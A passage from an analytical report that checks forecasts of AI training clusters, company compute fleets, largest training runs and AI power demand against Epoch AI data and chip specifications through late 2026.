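Colossus 2 is almost 50 percent larger than the cluster Aschenbrenner forecast for 2026. At the growth rate in Situational Awareness, that puts it about four months ahead of schedule (calculated here). But several companies share the site. SpaceX wrote in a stock market filing, quoted by Willison (2026), that it was training its Grok 5 model there while renting some of the capacity to Anthropic. The coding company Cursor also uses the site.

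Abilene is a fairer comparison because Epoch AI lists OpenAI as its only user. Cooling and other overhead add 20 to 50 percent to IT power, so the site needs 1.0 to 1.2 GW in total (calculated here). That is close to Aschenbrenner's figures for 2026, although OpenAI may never have used the whole site for a single run.

Four of the five sites need less than 1 kW of IT power per H100e. The exception, New Carlisle, uses Amazon's less efficient Trainium2 chips. However, Aschenbrenner's 1 kW was meant to include cooling, and with cooling Colossus 2 needs 1.0 to 1.3 kW (calculated here). An actual H100 needed 1,389 watts of IT power in 2024, so the chips at Colossus 2 represent an improvement of about 28 percent a year (also calculated here). Aschenbrenner expected almost no improvement, but his figure for 2024 was too low, and the two errors roughly cancel out in 2026.

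Epoch AI finds that the record for computing at a single site has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since August 2024, compared with 3.2 in Situational Awareness. The estimate is based on only ten record-setting observations, and when Epoch AI added random errors to the data, the results ranged from 2.3 to 5.1. The record for power has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which is a factor of 2.3 a year (calculated here). Power has therefore grown more slowly than in Situational Awareness's table, where it rises as fast as computing.

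Two other forecasts were too low. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projected that the leading machine would have 500,000 H100e and need 600 MW in June 2026. By the middle of that month, Colossus 2 had 1.1 million H100e and 946 MW of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. The paper had projected a machine of that size for June 2027. RAND expected a single training site to need up to 1 GW in 2028, and Colossus 2 passed that level two years early.

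The figures for Colossus 2 are more certain than most because SpaceX has disclosed its chip counts. The site started with about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips in October 2025 and added 110,000 newer GB300s by April 2026. SpaceX planned at least 220,000 more for the next phase, which Epoch AI believes was in place by June. For many other sites, Epoch AI has to infer the power from cooling equipment in satellite images. It expects the true IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of its estimate about 80 percent of the time.

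In 2025, SemiAnalysis expected xAI, now part of SpaceX, to pass Anthropic and Meta in data center capacity for a single training cluster by the third quarter of that year. On September 8, xAI's Colossus 2 had enough cooling for 200 MW but no chips running, by Epoch AI's estimate. New Carlisle had already had 300,000 H100e since June. Colossus 2 became the largest site about nine months later than SemiAnalysis's date. The comparison is inexact because SemiAnalysis was forecasting buildings ready for chips and may have counted xAI's two Memphis sites together.

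Growth in the size of the largest site will probably slow for a while. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It expected QTS Cedar Rapids to reach 3.5 million H100e in November 2027 and Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million in January 2028. Measured from Colossus 2's size in November 2026, the largest site would grow about 2.3 times a year (calculated here). The cluster Aschenbrenner forecasts for 2028 has 10 million H100e, nearly three times as many as Epoch AI expected at Hyperion.

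Even projected dates a few months away can slip. The same June projections put Prometheus at 1 million H100e in October and had Cedar Rapids opening with 990,000 in mid-November. In the November data, Prometheus has 770,000 and Cedar Rapids is not among the five largest sites.

### The leading fleets

OpenAI is the only leading developer that has disclosed its total capacity over several years. Its fleet needed 0.2 GW in late 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW by the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures to 103,000, 386,000 and 1.74 million H100e, a 17-fold increase in two years.

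To make the conversion, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's new chips each year match the mix that Nvidia was selling. It also assigns a 90 percent chance that OpenAI meant IT power rather than facility power. As a check, it estimated the fleet from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion for 2025 and got 1.64 million H100e, nearly the same result.

These are Epoch AI's estimates for the five developers at the end of 2025:

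| Developer | H100e (median) | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceX | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The figures for Google and Meta cover only their frontier AI divisions. Google as a whole owned about 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the world's total, but it rents many of them to other companies and uses others for its older products.

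Dean's forecast for *AI 2027* was close on computing. It gives the leading company 9 percent of the world's 18 million H100e at the end of 2025, or about 1.6 million (calculated here). In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e by then, of which perhaps 16 million were running. He estimates OpenAI's share of the running chips at 10 to 15 percent, slightly above Dean's 9 percent.

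Dean was right about the number of chips but underestimated how much power they would need. At Dean's average power per H100e for the world's chips that year, a fleet of 1.6 million H100e would need about 1.3 GW (calculated here), while OpenAI had 1.9 GW. Dean expected AI data centers worldwide to need 15 GW, but Epoch AI's estimate for the last quarter of 2025 is about 30 GW. RAND's forecast of 21 GW for 2025 was also too low.

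In 2024, SemiAnalysis forecast 40 GW of critical IT power for AI worldwide in 2026. That forecast looks more likely to be right, or even a little low. The computing power of newly sold AI chips is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, so AI power capacity should grow by more gigawatts in 2026 than it did in 2025, even though chips are becoming more efficient.

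The evidence for the end of 2026 consists of plans and partial spending data. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on computing during the year, about three times as much as in 2025, and You cites outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5 to 6 GW. If OpenAI's new chips are as efficient as those at Colossus 2, its 5 to 6 GW would amount to 5.4 to 6.6 million H100e (calculated here). The leading company in Dean's forecast has 5.3 million during most of 2026 and early 2027, so OpenAI is roughly on schedule. OpenAI's forecast power is again higher than the 3.7 GW that Dean's figures imply.

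But no single company has pulled ahead, as one does in the scenario. Anthropic's computing capacity grew from an estimated 209,000 H100e at the end of 2024 to 1.19 million a year later. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. It also finds that this spending is growing fourfold a year, while OpenAI's is growing threefold.

The size of Anthropic's fleet is less certain than OpenAI's. Epoch AI bases its estimate mainly on a capacity of 1.4 GW, which comes from a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors. OpenAI had a reason to make Anthropic's fleet look small, because it has promoted its computing capacity to investors as an advantage over Anthropic (taekim, *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*). Yet 1.4 GW is about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, while Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was only 42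 percent of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year might explain the difference.

If OpenAI's forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027 means 12 GW, You calculates that its power will grow 2.5 times a year from the end of 2025, a little more slowly than before. At Colossus 2's efficiency, 12 GW would run about 14 million H100e (calculated here), just below Dean's range of 15 to 20 million.

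### The largest training runs

In *AI 2027*, Agent-0 finishes training in May 2025 with 1e27 FLOP and Agent-1 in February 2026 with 4e27. The largest known run is still Grok 4's, at about 5e26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. That is about half of Agent-0's total and an eighth of Agent-1's.

xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, was nearly on the 4.2x-a-year trend that EPRI used. Extending that trend from GPT-4's 2e25 FLOP in March 2023 gives about 6e26 FLOP for Grok 4's release date and 4e27 for November 2026. Aschenbrenner's slower rate of half an order of magnitude a year gives 1.4e27 for November 2026 (all three figures are calculated here). No run with a published estimate comes close to either November 2026 figure.

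This could be largely a gap in the data. You writes that Epoch AI has limited data on closed models after early 2025, and the leading developers have released several generations of models since then. Some of the estimates are also weak. The one for Grok 4 relies on public statements from xAI that Epoch AI describes as often vague. Epoch AI infers the computation used for some models from benchmark scores because their developers reveal too little. That method is likely to mislead when developers learn to get better scores from the same computation.

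Informal estimates for the largest models of 2026, such as Anthropic's Mythos, are around 1e27 to 1.3e27 FLOP. A cluster of 200,000 H100s running 8-bit arithmetic at 40 percent utilization would reach 1.2e27 FLOP in 90 days and need about 300 MW (calculated here). If the informal estimates are right, the largest runs are on Aschenbrenner's trend and at about a third of both the 4.2x trend and Agent-1's total.

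Lack of hardware at the largest sites doesn't explain the shortfall. In December 2025, the largest data center could do more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4's each month (Lee, 2025, *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*). At that rate, it could have repeated Grok 4's training in less than six weeks. Colossus 2 could now do it in 11 days at 35 percent utilization. Both times are this report's calculations.

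Training runs have therefore probably grown more slowly than sites and fleets. When xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, the largest site had 200,000 H100e, and by November 2026 the largest site had more than seven times as many. Over that period, the largest run grew by a quarter if Grok 4 still holds the record, or about threefold if the informal estimates are right (all calculated here). An unpublished run of 3e27 FLOP, which outsiders might not know about, would mean that the largest run had grown about as fast as the largest site.

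### A review of Situational Awareness after one year

An early sign of the same split came in June 2025, when a reviewer checked Aschenbrenner's numbers against public data from company announcements, analysts' estimates and Epoch AI's database. The reviewer projected growth in training computation from GPT-4's level at half an order of magnitude a year, and interpolated between the rows of Aschenbrenner's two tables to get their implied values for mid-2025.

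| Mid-2025 | Implied by Situational Awareness | What the reviewer found |
|---|---|---|
| Annual AI investment | $300 billion | about $320 billion from four companies, not all of it for AI |
| AI chips shipped | 15 to 20 million | 12 to 16 million |
| Share of US electricity | about 3 percent | 2.3 to 2.9 percent |
| Chips in the largest training run | 300,000 H100e | 100,000 to 150,000 |
| Power of the largest training run | 0.3 GW | about 0.15 GW |

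Grok 3 was about 2.5 times above the line for training computation, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's recent models were 1.6 to 3 times below it. AI revenue had passed Aschenbrenner's first milestone but was growing more slowly than he expected. The reviewer concluded that the forecasts were mostly on track, with the largest single run about half an order of magnitude behind.

The review usefully separates totals from the largest run, but some of its comparisons are generous. Its electricity figure includes capacity that companies had only contracted or started building. It also cites Meta's Llama 4 as an example of a 100,000-chip run, but a reader pointed out that Meta had used only 32,000 H100s for it.

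The reviewer blamed the lag on networking, cooling and power delivery. Later data suggest that these are not the whole explanation. Epoch AI estimates that New Carlisle reached 300,000 H100e on June 23, 2025, the size that Aschenbrenner's table implies for that month. A large enough site therefore appears to have existed, but no developer is known to have used one for a run of that size.

### Where the rest of the computing went

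The shift from pre-training to post-training explains the timing best. Epoch AI argues that after the first reasoning models in September 2024, tripling post-training improved models at least as much as tripling pre-training and, because post-training was still so small, cost far less. Developers also found the new techniques easier to develop on smaller models, because training for reasoning requires running the model over and over, which takes longer and costs more with a large one.

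A large run had also disappointed OpenAI. Transformer, an AI news site, reported that You believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. According to Transformer, GPT-5 would have needed about 1e27 FLOP of pre-training to continue the pattern of earlier GPT models. OpenAI used less for GPT-5 than it had for GPT-4.5.

Apart from serving customers, developers use most of their computing for experiments. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared OpenAI with two much smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public. They estimated the computation behind each company's released models, converted it to dollars using typical rental prices and utilization, and divided it by the company's research and development spending on computing.

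| Company | R&D spending on computing | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6 percent |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6 percent |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3 percent |

The rest paid for experiments, for generating training data, and for models that the companies never released. These are shares of spending, and they would probably be higher if measured in FLOP, since chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share is about 12 percent.

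These figures are hard to reconcile with Dean's estimate that training runs took 40 percent of OpenAI's computing in 2024 and experiments only 4 percent. OpenAI's cloud bill that year was $6.8 billion, so about $500 million for final runs would be 7 percent of it (calculated here). Dean's category is broader, since it can include training for models that OpenAI didn't release, but that probably doesn't explain such a large difference. If the share of computing used for final runs is closer to 7 percent than 40, a company can be on Dean's schedule for chips and still fall far short of Agent-1.

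A low share alone can't explain why final runs grew more slowly than the fleet, however, because runs that took the same share every year would grow as fast as the fleet. Other uses must have taken an increasing share.

Serving customers accounts for some of that increase. OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024. By this report's calculation, research and development fell from roughly 74 percent of its cloud bill to 55 percent, if the projected $9 billion for 2025 was right. That would leave research with about a quarter less computing than it would have had at a constant share, a small effect next to the more than fourfold growth of OpenAI's fleet. Most of the shortfall must therefore come from choices within research, such as running more experiments and training smaller models.

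Customer demand may have had a stronger effect in 2026, because using chips for training meant giving up more revenue. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter, and rental prices for AI chips had risen about 30 percent by May, according to You. SpaceX agreed to rent capacity at both Colossus sites to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month instead of keeping all of it for its own models.

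Until developers disclose more about their runs, sites and fleets can show only that they have the chips for larger ones.

| Forecast | Date | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness, largest cluster | 2026 | 1 million H100e, 1 GW | Largest site has 1.48 million H100e and 1.2 GW of IT power |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, leading machine | June 2026 | 500,000 H100e, 600 MW | Largest site had 1.1 million H100e and 946 MW of IT power |
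| RAND, one training site | 2028 | Up to 1 GW | Largest site passed 1 GW in 2026 |
| Dean, leading company's fleet | End of 2025 | 1.6 million H100e, 1.3 GW | OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e and 1.9 GW |
| Dean, all AI worldwide | End of 2025 | 18 million H100e, 15 GW | 16 to 20 million H100e, about 30 GW |
| Dean, Agent-0 | May 2025 | 1e27 FLOP | Largest known run was Grok 3, about 4e26 |
| Dean, Agent-1 | February 2026 | 4e27 FLOP | Largest known run was Grok 4, about 5e26 |
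| EPRI's 4.2x trend, extended from GPT-4 | November 2026 | 4e27 FLOP | No larger run known, informal estimates up to 1.3e27 |

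## The forecasts in the same unit and at the same date

The forecasts of the power needed for the largest training run of 2030 range from 4 to 100 GW. Three of them extrapolate the growth of training computation, and their estimates of the run's total computation are much closer together, between 2e29 and 5e29 FLOP.

### Converting the figures

Where a forecast gives a number of chips but no FLOP, the conversion assumes a run of 100 days at 35 percent utilization with 16-bit arithmetic. One H100e then performs about 3e21 FLOP. The 2030 cluster in Situational Awareness' *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* has 100 million H100e, which gives

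**1e8 × 1e15 × 0.35 × 8.64e6 seconds ≈ 3e29 FLOP**

As a check, that cluster is 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's, and multiplying GPT-4's 2e25 FLOP of training compute by 10,000 gives 2e29 FLOP. Any figure not credited to a forecaster is this report's own calculation.

Forecasts "for 2030" can be for dates almost a year apart, which matters because training computation grows about fourfold in a year. EPRI's range is for the start of 2030, and the extrapolation in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* is for June. Situational Awareness counts in two-year steps from GPT-4, which finished training in August 2022, so its last row falls in August 2030. RAND seems to count to the end of each year, because its 21 GW for 2025 includes capacity added during that year. RAND's *How Much Power Will AI Systems Need?* (2025) estimates that AI data centers could need 10 GW of additional capacity in 2025, on top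 of the 10.7 GW that existed when the year began.

### The largest training run

In the table, P marks a published figure and C one calculated here. An empty cell means that there is no fair conversion.

| Forecast | Measures | Latest date | GW, 2028 | H100e, 2028 | FLOP, 2028 | GW, 2030 | H100e, 2030 | FLOP, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | Largest cluster | 2030 | 10 (P) | 10 million (P) | 3e28 (C) | 100 (P) | 100 million (P) | 3e29 (C) |
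| Epoch AI, August 2024 | Feasible run | 2030 | | | 1e28 (C) | 6 (P) | 14 million (C) | 2e29 (P) |
| RAND | One training site | 2030 | up to 1 (P) | | | up to 8 (P) | | |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | Leading machine | June 2030 | 2 (P) | 3 million (P) | 9e27 (C) | 9 (P) | 20 million (P) | 6e28 (C) |
| Dean | Leading company's run | December 2027 | 1.6 (C) | 2.9 million (C) | 1e28 (P) | 9 to 18 (C) | 25 to 50 million (C) | 8e28 to 1.5e29 (C) |
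| Anthropic, July 2025 | One run | 2028 | 5 (P) | 11 million (C) | 3e28 (C) | | | |
| EPRI | Largest run | Start of 2030 | 1 to 2 (P) | 1.3 to 2.6 million (C) | 2e28 to 3e28 (C) | 4 to 16 (P) | 17 to 35 million (C) | 3e29 to 5e29 (C) |

SemiAnalysis has no row in the table because it forecasts total capacity rather than the size of a training run. Dean's cells for 2028 describe the scenario's last run, in late 2027, and those for 2030 come from the rough extension of Dean's model.

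Two methods give nearly the same number of chips for Epoch AI's run. A fourfold gain in efficiency cuts the power per H100e from 1,700 watts to 425, so 6 GW is enough for 14 million H100e. Performing 2e29 FLOP in 216 days, using 8-bit arithmetic at 40 percent utilization, takes 13 million. The 2028 cells for power and chips are empty because Epoch AI doesn't say in which year developers will switch to 8-bit.

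EPRI publishes a growth rate for training computation, 4.2 times a year, but no total for 2030. Starting from Grok 3's 4e26 FLOP, that rate gives 3e28 in early 2028 and 5e29 in early 2030. But EPRI's power range starts from a trend line at 80 MW, and Grok 3 needed 150 MW. Scaling the computation down in proportion gives 3e29 for 2030, the lower figure in the table. The chip numbers also start from 80 MW, which is 53,000 H100e at EPRI's 1,500 watts each. If computation grows 4.2 times a year and runs get 15 percent longer each year, the cluster's speed has to grow 3.65 times a year, reaching 35 million H100e in 2030. A run that uses 8-bit arithmetic needs half as many.

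The conversion for Anthropic is the least certain. It divides 5 GW by 440 watts per H100e, which is Dean's figure for chips made in 2027, reduced by one more year of efficiency gains. Real hardware has needed about twice as much power as Dean expected. In late 2025, about 30 GW of AI capacity worldwide powered 15 to 20 million H100e (the lower number is from Epoch AI's introduction to its data center hub), or 1,500 to 2,000 watts each. If Anthropic's chips need 650 watts per H100e in 2028, 5 GW will power 7.7 million H100e.

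RAND's estimates for one site, which TweakTown reprints, are left in gigawatts here. Converting them would require assuming a power draw per chip and a run length, and those assumptions would largely determine the result.

### How closely the forecasts agree on computation

The 2030 forecasts from Situational Awareness, Epoch AI and EPRI differ by at most a factor of three in FLOP, but the power figures differ by a factor of 25.

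The two forecasts that start from machines or chip production are lower, at 6e28 to 1.5e29 FLOP, and much of the difference comes from converting them with a 100-day, 16-bit run. A run under Epoch AI's assumptions (216 days, 8-bit arithmetic and 40 percent utilization) gets about five times as much computation from each chip. With such a run, the machine in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* would reach 3e29 FLOP, and the extension of Dean's model would reach 4e29 to 7e29.

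But the same terms would raise Aschenbrenner's cluster to 1.5e30 FLOP, so they don't make all the forecasts agree. Epoch AI gets 9e29 FLOP from 100 million H100e, three times the table's figure for the same number of chips in Situational Awareness. The forecasts therefore differ more on chips (14 to 100 million) than on FLOP, though much less than on power.

Moving all the forecasts to the middle of 2030 makes them agree somewhat less. Situational Awareness, Epoch AI and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* hardly change, since their figures already fall between June and August. Adding about half a year of growth to EPRI's forecast raises it to 6 to 28 GW and 6e29 to 9e29 FLOP. At the same date, the three computation forecasts differ by a factor of four or five, and the power forecasts by a factor of about 17.

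The 2028 forecasts show the same pattern, ranging from 9e27 to 3e28 FLOP of computation and from 1 to 10 GW of power. Anthropic's run and Aschenbrenner's cluster have almost the same number of chips, 11 million and 10 million, but Anthropic expects to need only half the power. At 650 watts per H100e, Anthropic's power figure would be a quarter below Aschenbrenner's, which is close by the standards of these forecasts.

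Data center plans fit the lower figures for 2028 more easily. The 3.7 million H100e that Epoch AI expected at Hyperion in January 2028 would be enough for the 3 million in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. A run using 10 million H100e would need several sites. Epoch AI's projections add up to 6.5 million H100e at Google's 17 listed sites by April 2028 and 5.5 million at Meta's six. These sums are probably too low, because Epoch AI doesn't track every site and lists several of OpenAI's Stargate sites without projecting any chips for them. OpenAI's own target for 2027 implies a fleet of about 14 million. Even so, a run of 10 million H100e in 2028 would use most of what a leading company is likely to have.

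The 2027 forecasts can be compared without extending Dean's model. The two largest runs in *AI 2027* need 1.3 GW early that year and 1.6 GW at the end of it, not far below the 2 GW in Anthropic's July paper. That is 1.9 to 2.9 million H100e for Dean and, at Dean's 550 watts per H100e, 3.6 million for Anthropic. Interpolating between the rows of Situational Awareness gives 3.2 million. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* forecasts only 1 million in June 2027. Anthropic's earlier forecast of 5 GW in 2027 is much higher than all of these and would have required 9 million H100e, three times as many as Dean's largest run.

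### Total AI capacity

Forecasts of total capacity need separate columns for the United States and the world, and critical IT power has to be listed separately from facility power.

| Forecast | Power counted | World, 2028 | US, 2028 | World, 2030 | US, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, March 2024 | Critical IT | 80 GW (P) | 56 GW (P) | | |
| SemiAnalysis, with cooling added | Facility | 100 to 104 GW (C) | 70 to 73 GW (C) | | |
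| RAND | Facility | 117 GW (P) | | 327 GW (P) | |
| Anthropic | Facility | | at least 50 GW (P) | | |
| Dean (December 2027, extended to 2030) | Facility | 62 GW (P) | 50 GW (P) | 225 GW (C) | |
| Epoch AI, August 2024 | Facility | | | | 30 GW (P) |
| EPRI | Facility | | | 60 to 140 GW (P) | 30 to 70 GW (P) |
| Situational Awareness | Average consumption | 97 GW (C) | | 485 GW (C) | |

Situational Awareness gives its world totals as shares of US electricity production, which averages 485 GW. The capacity needed for that much consumption would be larger. SemiAnalysis' 2026 forecast is missing because it counts yearly additions for all kinds of data centers.

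The totals agree well through 2028. RAND's 68 GW for 2027 is close to Dean's 62 GW for that December, and SemiAnalysis' 2028 figure, with cooling included, is within 15 percent of RAND's. The US column is less consistent. Dean puts 80 percent of the world's AI power in the United States while EPRI assumes half, so RAND's US cells are empty.

The world totals for 2030 range from 60 to 485 GW, partly because the forecasts again use different dates. EPRI reports that RAND took its growth rate of 70 percent a year from Epoch AI's estimate of how fast chip production could expand. EPRI applied the same rate and got 140 GW, less than half of RAND's total, but EPRI's figure is for the start of 2030 and RAND's appears to be for the end. Removing a year of growth lowers RAND's total to 192 GW. The remaining gap comes from the first three years, when capacity in RAND's projection grows faster than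 70 percent a year.

Capacity was 30 GW at the end of 2025. It would have to grow by a factor of 1.6 a year to reach RAND's 327 GW by the end of 2030, and by a factor of about 1.5 a year to reach EPRI's 140 GW by the start of 2030.

Situational Awareness and RAND differ by a factor of 1.5 on the total and by a factor of 12 on the largest single site or cluster.

### Shared data and shared authors

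Much of the agreement comes from forecasters using the same sources. Epoch AI's 2024 study and EPRI's both take their growth rates from Epoch AI's records of past training runs. Dean also takes the trends in chip speed and energy efficiency from Epoch AI. Situational Awareness relies on SemiAnalysis for the size of GPT-4's cluster and the power of an H100, and on Epoch AI for how fast computing gets cheaper. Epoch AI compared its forecast of 30 GW in 2030 with SemiAnalysis's figure of 3 GW for North American AI capacity in 2023.

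The forecasts also have contributors in common. Pilz led both the RAND report and *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, so the latter's observation that its 9 GW matches RAND's estimate is hardly independent confirmation. The paper's other three authors were all affiliated with Epoch AI, and it thanks David Owen, who then co-led EPRI's forecast, for guidance. Dean thanks Pilz and Lennart Heim, another of the paper's authors. EPRI used RAND's estimate of existing capacity to set its starting point and cited the supercomputer data to support its slower forecast.

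Even company plans are less independent than they look. Situational Awareness, Epoch AI, IFP and EPRI all mention the supercomputer that Microsoft and OpenAI were reportedly planning for 2028, and Anthropic cites IFP to support its 5 GW figure. By August 2025, when EPRI listed the project as "possibly canceled", press reports about it had already helped make multi-gigawatt clusters look plausible in four other publications.

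Situational Awareness and Epoch AI reached similar totals for 2030 partly by luck. Aschenbrenner projects that computation will grow by a factor of 3.2 a year from GPT-4 in 2022. Epoch AI projects growth by a factor of 4.1 a year from Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, which took only twice as much computation as GPT-4. Epoch AI's faster growth and later start nearly cancel out. With Epoch AI's growth rate, Aschenbrenner's total for 2030 would have been 1.6e30 FLOP, eight times Epoch AI's.

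The seven rows of the main table are therefore based on perhaps three separate lines of evidence: the past growth of training computation, chipmakers' plans for expanding production, and what developers say they intend to build. Dean's estimate of chip production is the best check on the extrapolations, because it depends mostly on packaging and memory capacity. Anthropic's internal projections may be another check, but outsiders can't tell what went into them. If training computation grows more slowly than Epoch AI's records suggest, the forecasts by Epoch AI and EPRI will both be too high, and their agreement doesn't make that error less likely.

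## Which assumptions produce the gaps

Five differences explain the gap between the 100 GW in *Situational Awareness* and the 6 GW in Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, and the disagreement about total computation is one of the smaller ones. Each row of the table starts from the result of the row above. Factors and adjusted figures in this section are this report's own calculations unless otherwise credited.

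| Change | Factor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness, cluster in 2030 | | 100 GW |
| Each H100e needs 425 watts instead of 1,000 | 2.4 | 43 GW |
| Training uses 8-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic | 2 | 21 GW |
| The run lasts 216 days instead of 100 | 2.2 | 10 GW |
| The run takes 2e29 FLOP instead of 3e29 | 1.5 | 6.5 GW |
| Utilization is 40 percent instead of 35 | 1.1 | 5.7 GW |

Fewer watts per H100e and the switch to 8-bit arithmetic together account for a factor of 4.7 in the gap of about 17, which is more than half of it on a logarithmic scale. The run length of 100 days is an inference, because Aschenbrenner doesn't give one. He attributes all the growth in computation to bigger clusters, so his runs should stay about as long as GPT-4's, which took 90 to 100 days.

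### Energy efficiency

EPRI assumes that efficiency improves by 33 to 52 percent a year. Applying those rates to Aschenbrenner's cluster from 2024 to 2030 gives

**100 GW / 1.33^6 ≈ 18 GW**

**100 GW / 1.52^6 ≈ 8 GW**

The higher result is just above EPRI's range of 4 to 16 GW, and the lower one is within it. This comparison slightly understates the gap between the forecasts, because an H100 in 2024 needed more than Aschenbrenner's 1,000 watts. Starting from EPRI's 1,500 watts instead gives 27 and 12 GW.

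Nvidia's Rubin chips, in full production by mid-2026, are a good test of the assumed rates. Nvidia describes a 100 MW data center with 40,000 of them, or 2,500 watts per chip. That design relies on MaxLPS, power management software that fits up to 40 percent more chips into the same power budget, according to Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*. Without MaxLPS, each chip would need 3,500 watts. A training run may not get the full benefit because it keeps nearly all its chips busy at once.

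Foxconn, which assembles Nvidia's servers, expects a gigawatt to power up to 3,557 racks, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. At 72 chips per rack, that is 3,900 watts per chip.

The cluster in Situational Awareness has a rated speed of 1e23 FLOP per second. This is the power that different chips would need to reach it:

| Chip | Watts per chip | At 16-bit precision | At 8-bit precision |
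|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,500 | 150 GW | 75 GW |
| Rubin, Nvidia's design | 2,500 | 63 GW | 14 GW |
| Rubin, without MaxLPS | 3,500 | 88 GW | 20 GW |
| Rubin, Foxconn's racks | 3,900 | 98 GW | 22 GW |

Rubin reached full production about three and a half years after the H100. Over that time, efficiency improved by 13 to 28 percent a year at 16-bit precision and by 41 to 61 percent a year at 8-bit. EPRI's lower rate of 33 percent is therefore too high for 16-bit arithmetic and too low for 8-bit.

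Nvidia chose to double the width of Rubin's circuits for 4-bit and 8-bit arithmetic and leave the 16-bit circuits as they were, as Chu, Patel and Nishball explain in *Vera Rubin* (2026). Rubin is about 3.5 times as fast as Blackwell at 8-bit precision but only 1.6 times as fast at 16-bit. The chip's own power rose from 1,000–1,400 watts to 1,800–2,300 watts, so Rubin does hardly any more 16-bit work per watt than Blackwell. Dean had expected a Rubin chip to reach 6e15 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, but Nvidia lists 4e15.

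This supports Aschenbrenner's view that efficiency gains come largely from less precise arithmetic, but those gains had far more room to grow than he assumed by keeping power flat at 1 kW. Going from H100s at 16-bit precision to Rubins at 8-bit cuts the power by a factor of 7 to 10. EPRI's upper rate gives a factor of 8 over five years, so on paper the chips of 2026 already provide about the gain that EPRI projected for 2030 in its most optimistic case.

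It is uncertain whether developers will train their largest models in 8-bit. According to EPRI, DeepSeek trained its V3 model partly in 8-bit, and Nvidia has trained a model in 8-bit too. Nvidia also lists a 4-bit training speed for Rubin that is twice the 8-bit speed. Training at that speed would reduce the power needed for Aschenbrenner's cluster to between 7 and 11 GW. Real gains will probably be smaller than the rated ones. Rubin's 8-bit speed is almost nine times the H100's, but its memory is only about five times as fast, so the chips may spend more time waiting for data.

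Some of Nvidia's advertised gains are much larger, including up to 30 times as much work per megawatt as the GB300, the last Blackwell system. That figure is for answering requests with one particular model. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) compared early Rubin results from the cloud company CoreWeave with current Blackwell benchmarks, and found that Rubin produced about twice the GB300's output per megawatt at ordinary response speeds and about four times at higher speeds. For training, EPRI recommends comparing chips by their peak speed instead.

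After Rubin, Nvidia plans an architecture called Feynman. Ibarra and colleagues expect it to be a much bigger change than Rubin was, with stacked chips, so 16-bit efficiency may start improving again. If efficiency improves by 33 percent a year from mid-2026 to mid-2030, the computing speed in Aschenbrenner's forecast will need 20 to 31 GW at 16-bit precision, or 5 to 7 GW at 8-bit.

A 100 GW cluster could still be built if companies kept using that much power and used the extra computation, as Aschenbrenner expects. A 100-day run would then reach roughly 1e30 to 6e30 FLOP. The upper end of Epoch AI's 80 percent interval for what chip supply allows in 2030 is 5e30, so such a run would need nearly everything the chip industry could plausibly provide, or more.

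### Starting point and date

With power growing 2.6 times a year, two forecasts "for 2028" can differ by a factor of 2.6 if one is for January and the other for December. EPRI's starting point matters almost as much, since starting its trend line at the 150 MW of Grok 3's cluster instead of 80 MW multiplies every later figure by 1.9.

| Growth per year | Start of 2028, from 80 MW | End of 2028, from 80 MW | Start of 2028, from 150 MW | End of 2028, from 150 MW |
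|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2x | 0.9 GW | 1.9 GW | 1.6 GW | 3.5 GW |
| 2.6x | 1.4 GW | 3.7 GW | 2.6 GW | 6.9 GW |
| 2.9x | 2.0 GW | 5.7 GW | 3.7 GW | 10.6 GW |

Anthropic's July 2025 paper projects 5 GW for 2028 without specifying a month. That is three or four times EPRI's central figure, but the two forecasts may not disagree about growth. If Grok 3 is the starting point, growth at EPRI's rate leads to more than 5 GW before the end of 2028.

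EPRI acknowledges that its data also lag the start of current training runs. Developers rarely disclose when a run begins, so the delay is at least several months. If the lag is five months, the power in use on a given date is about 1.5 times what the trend shows.

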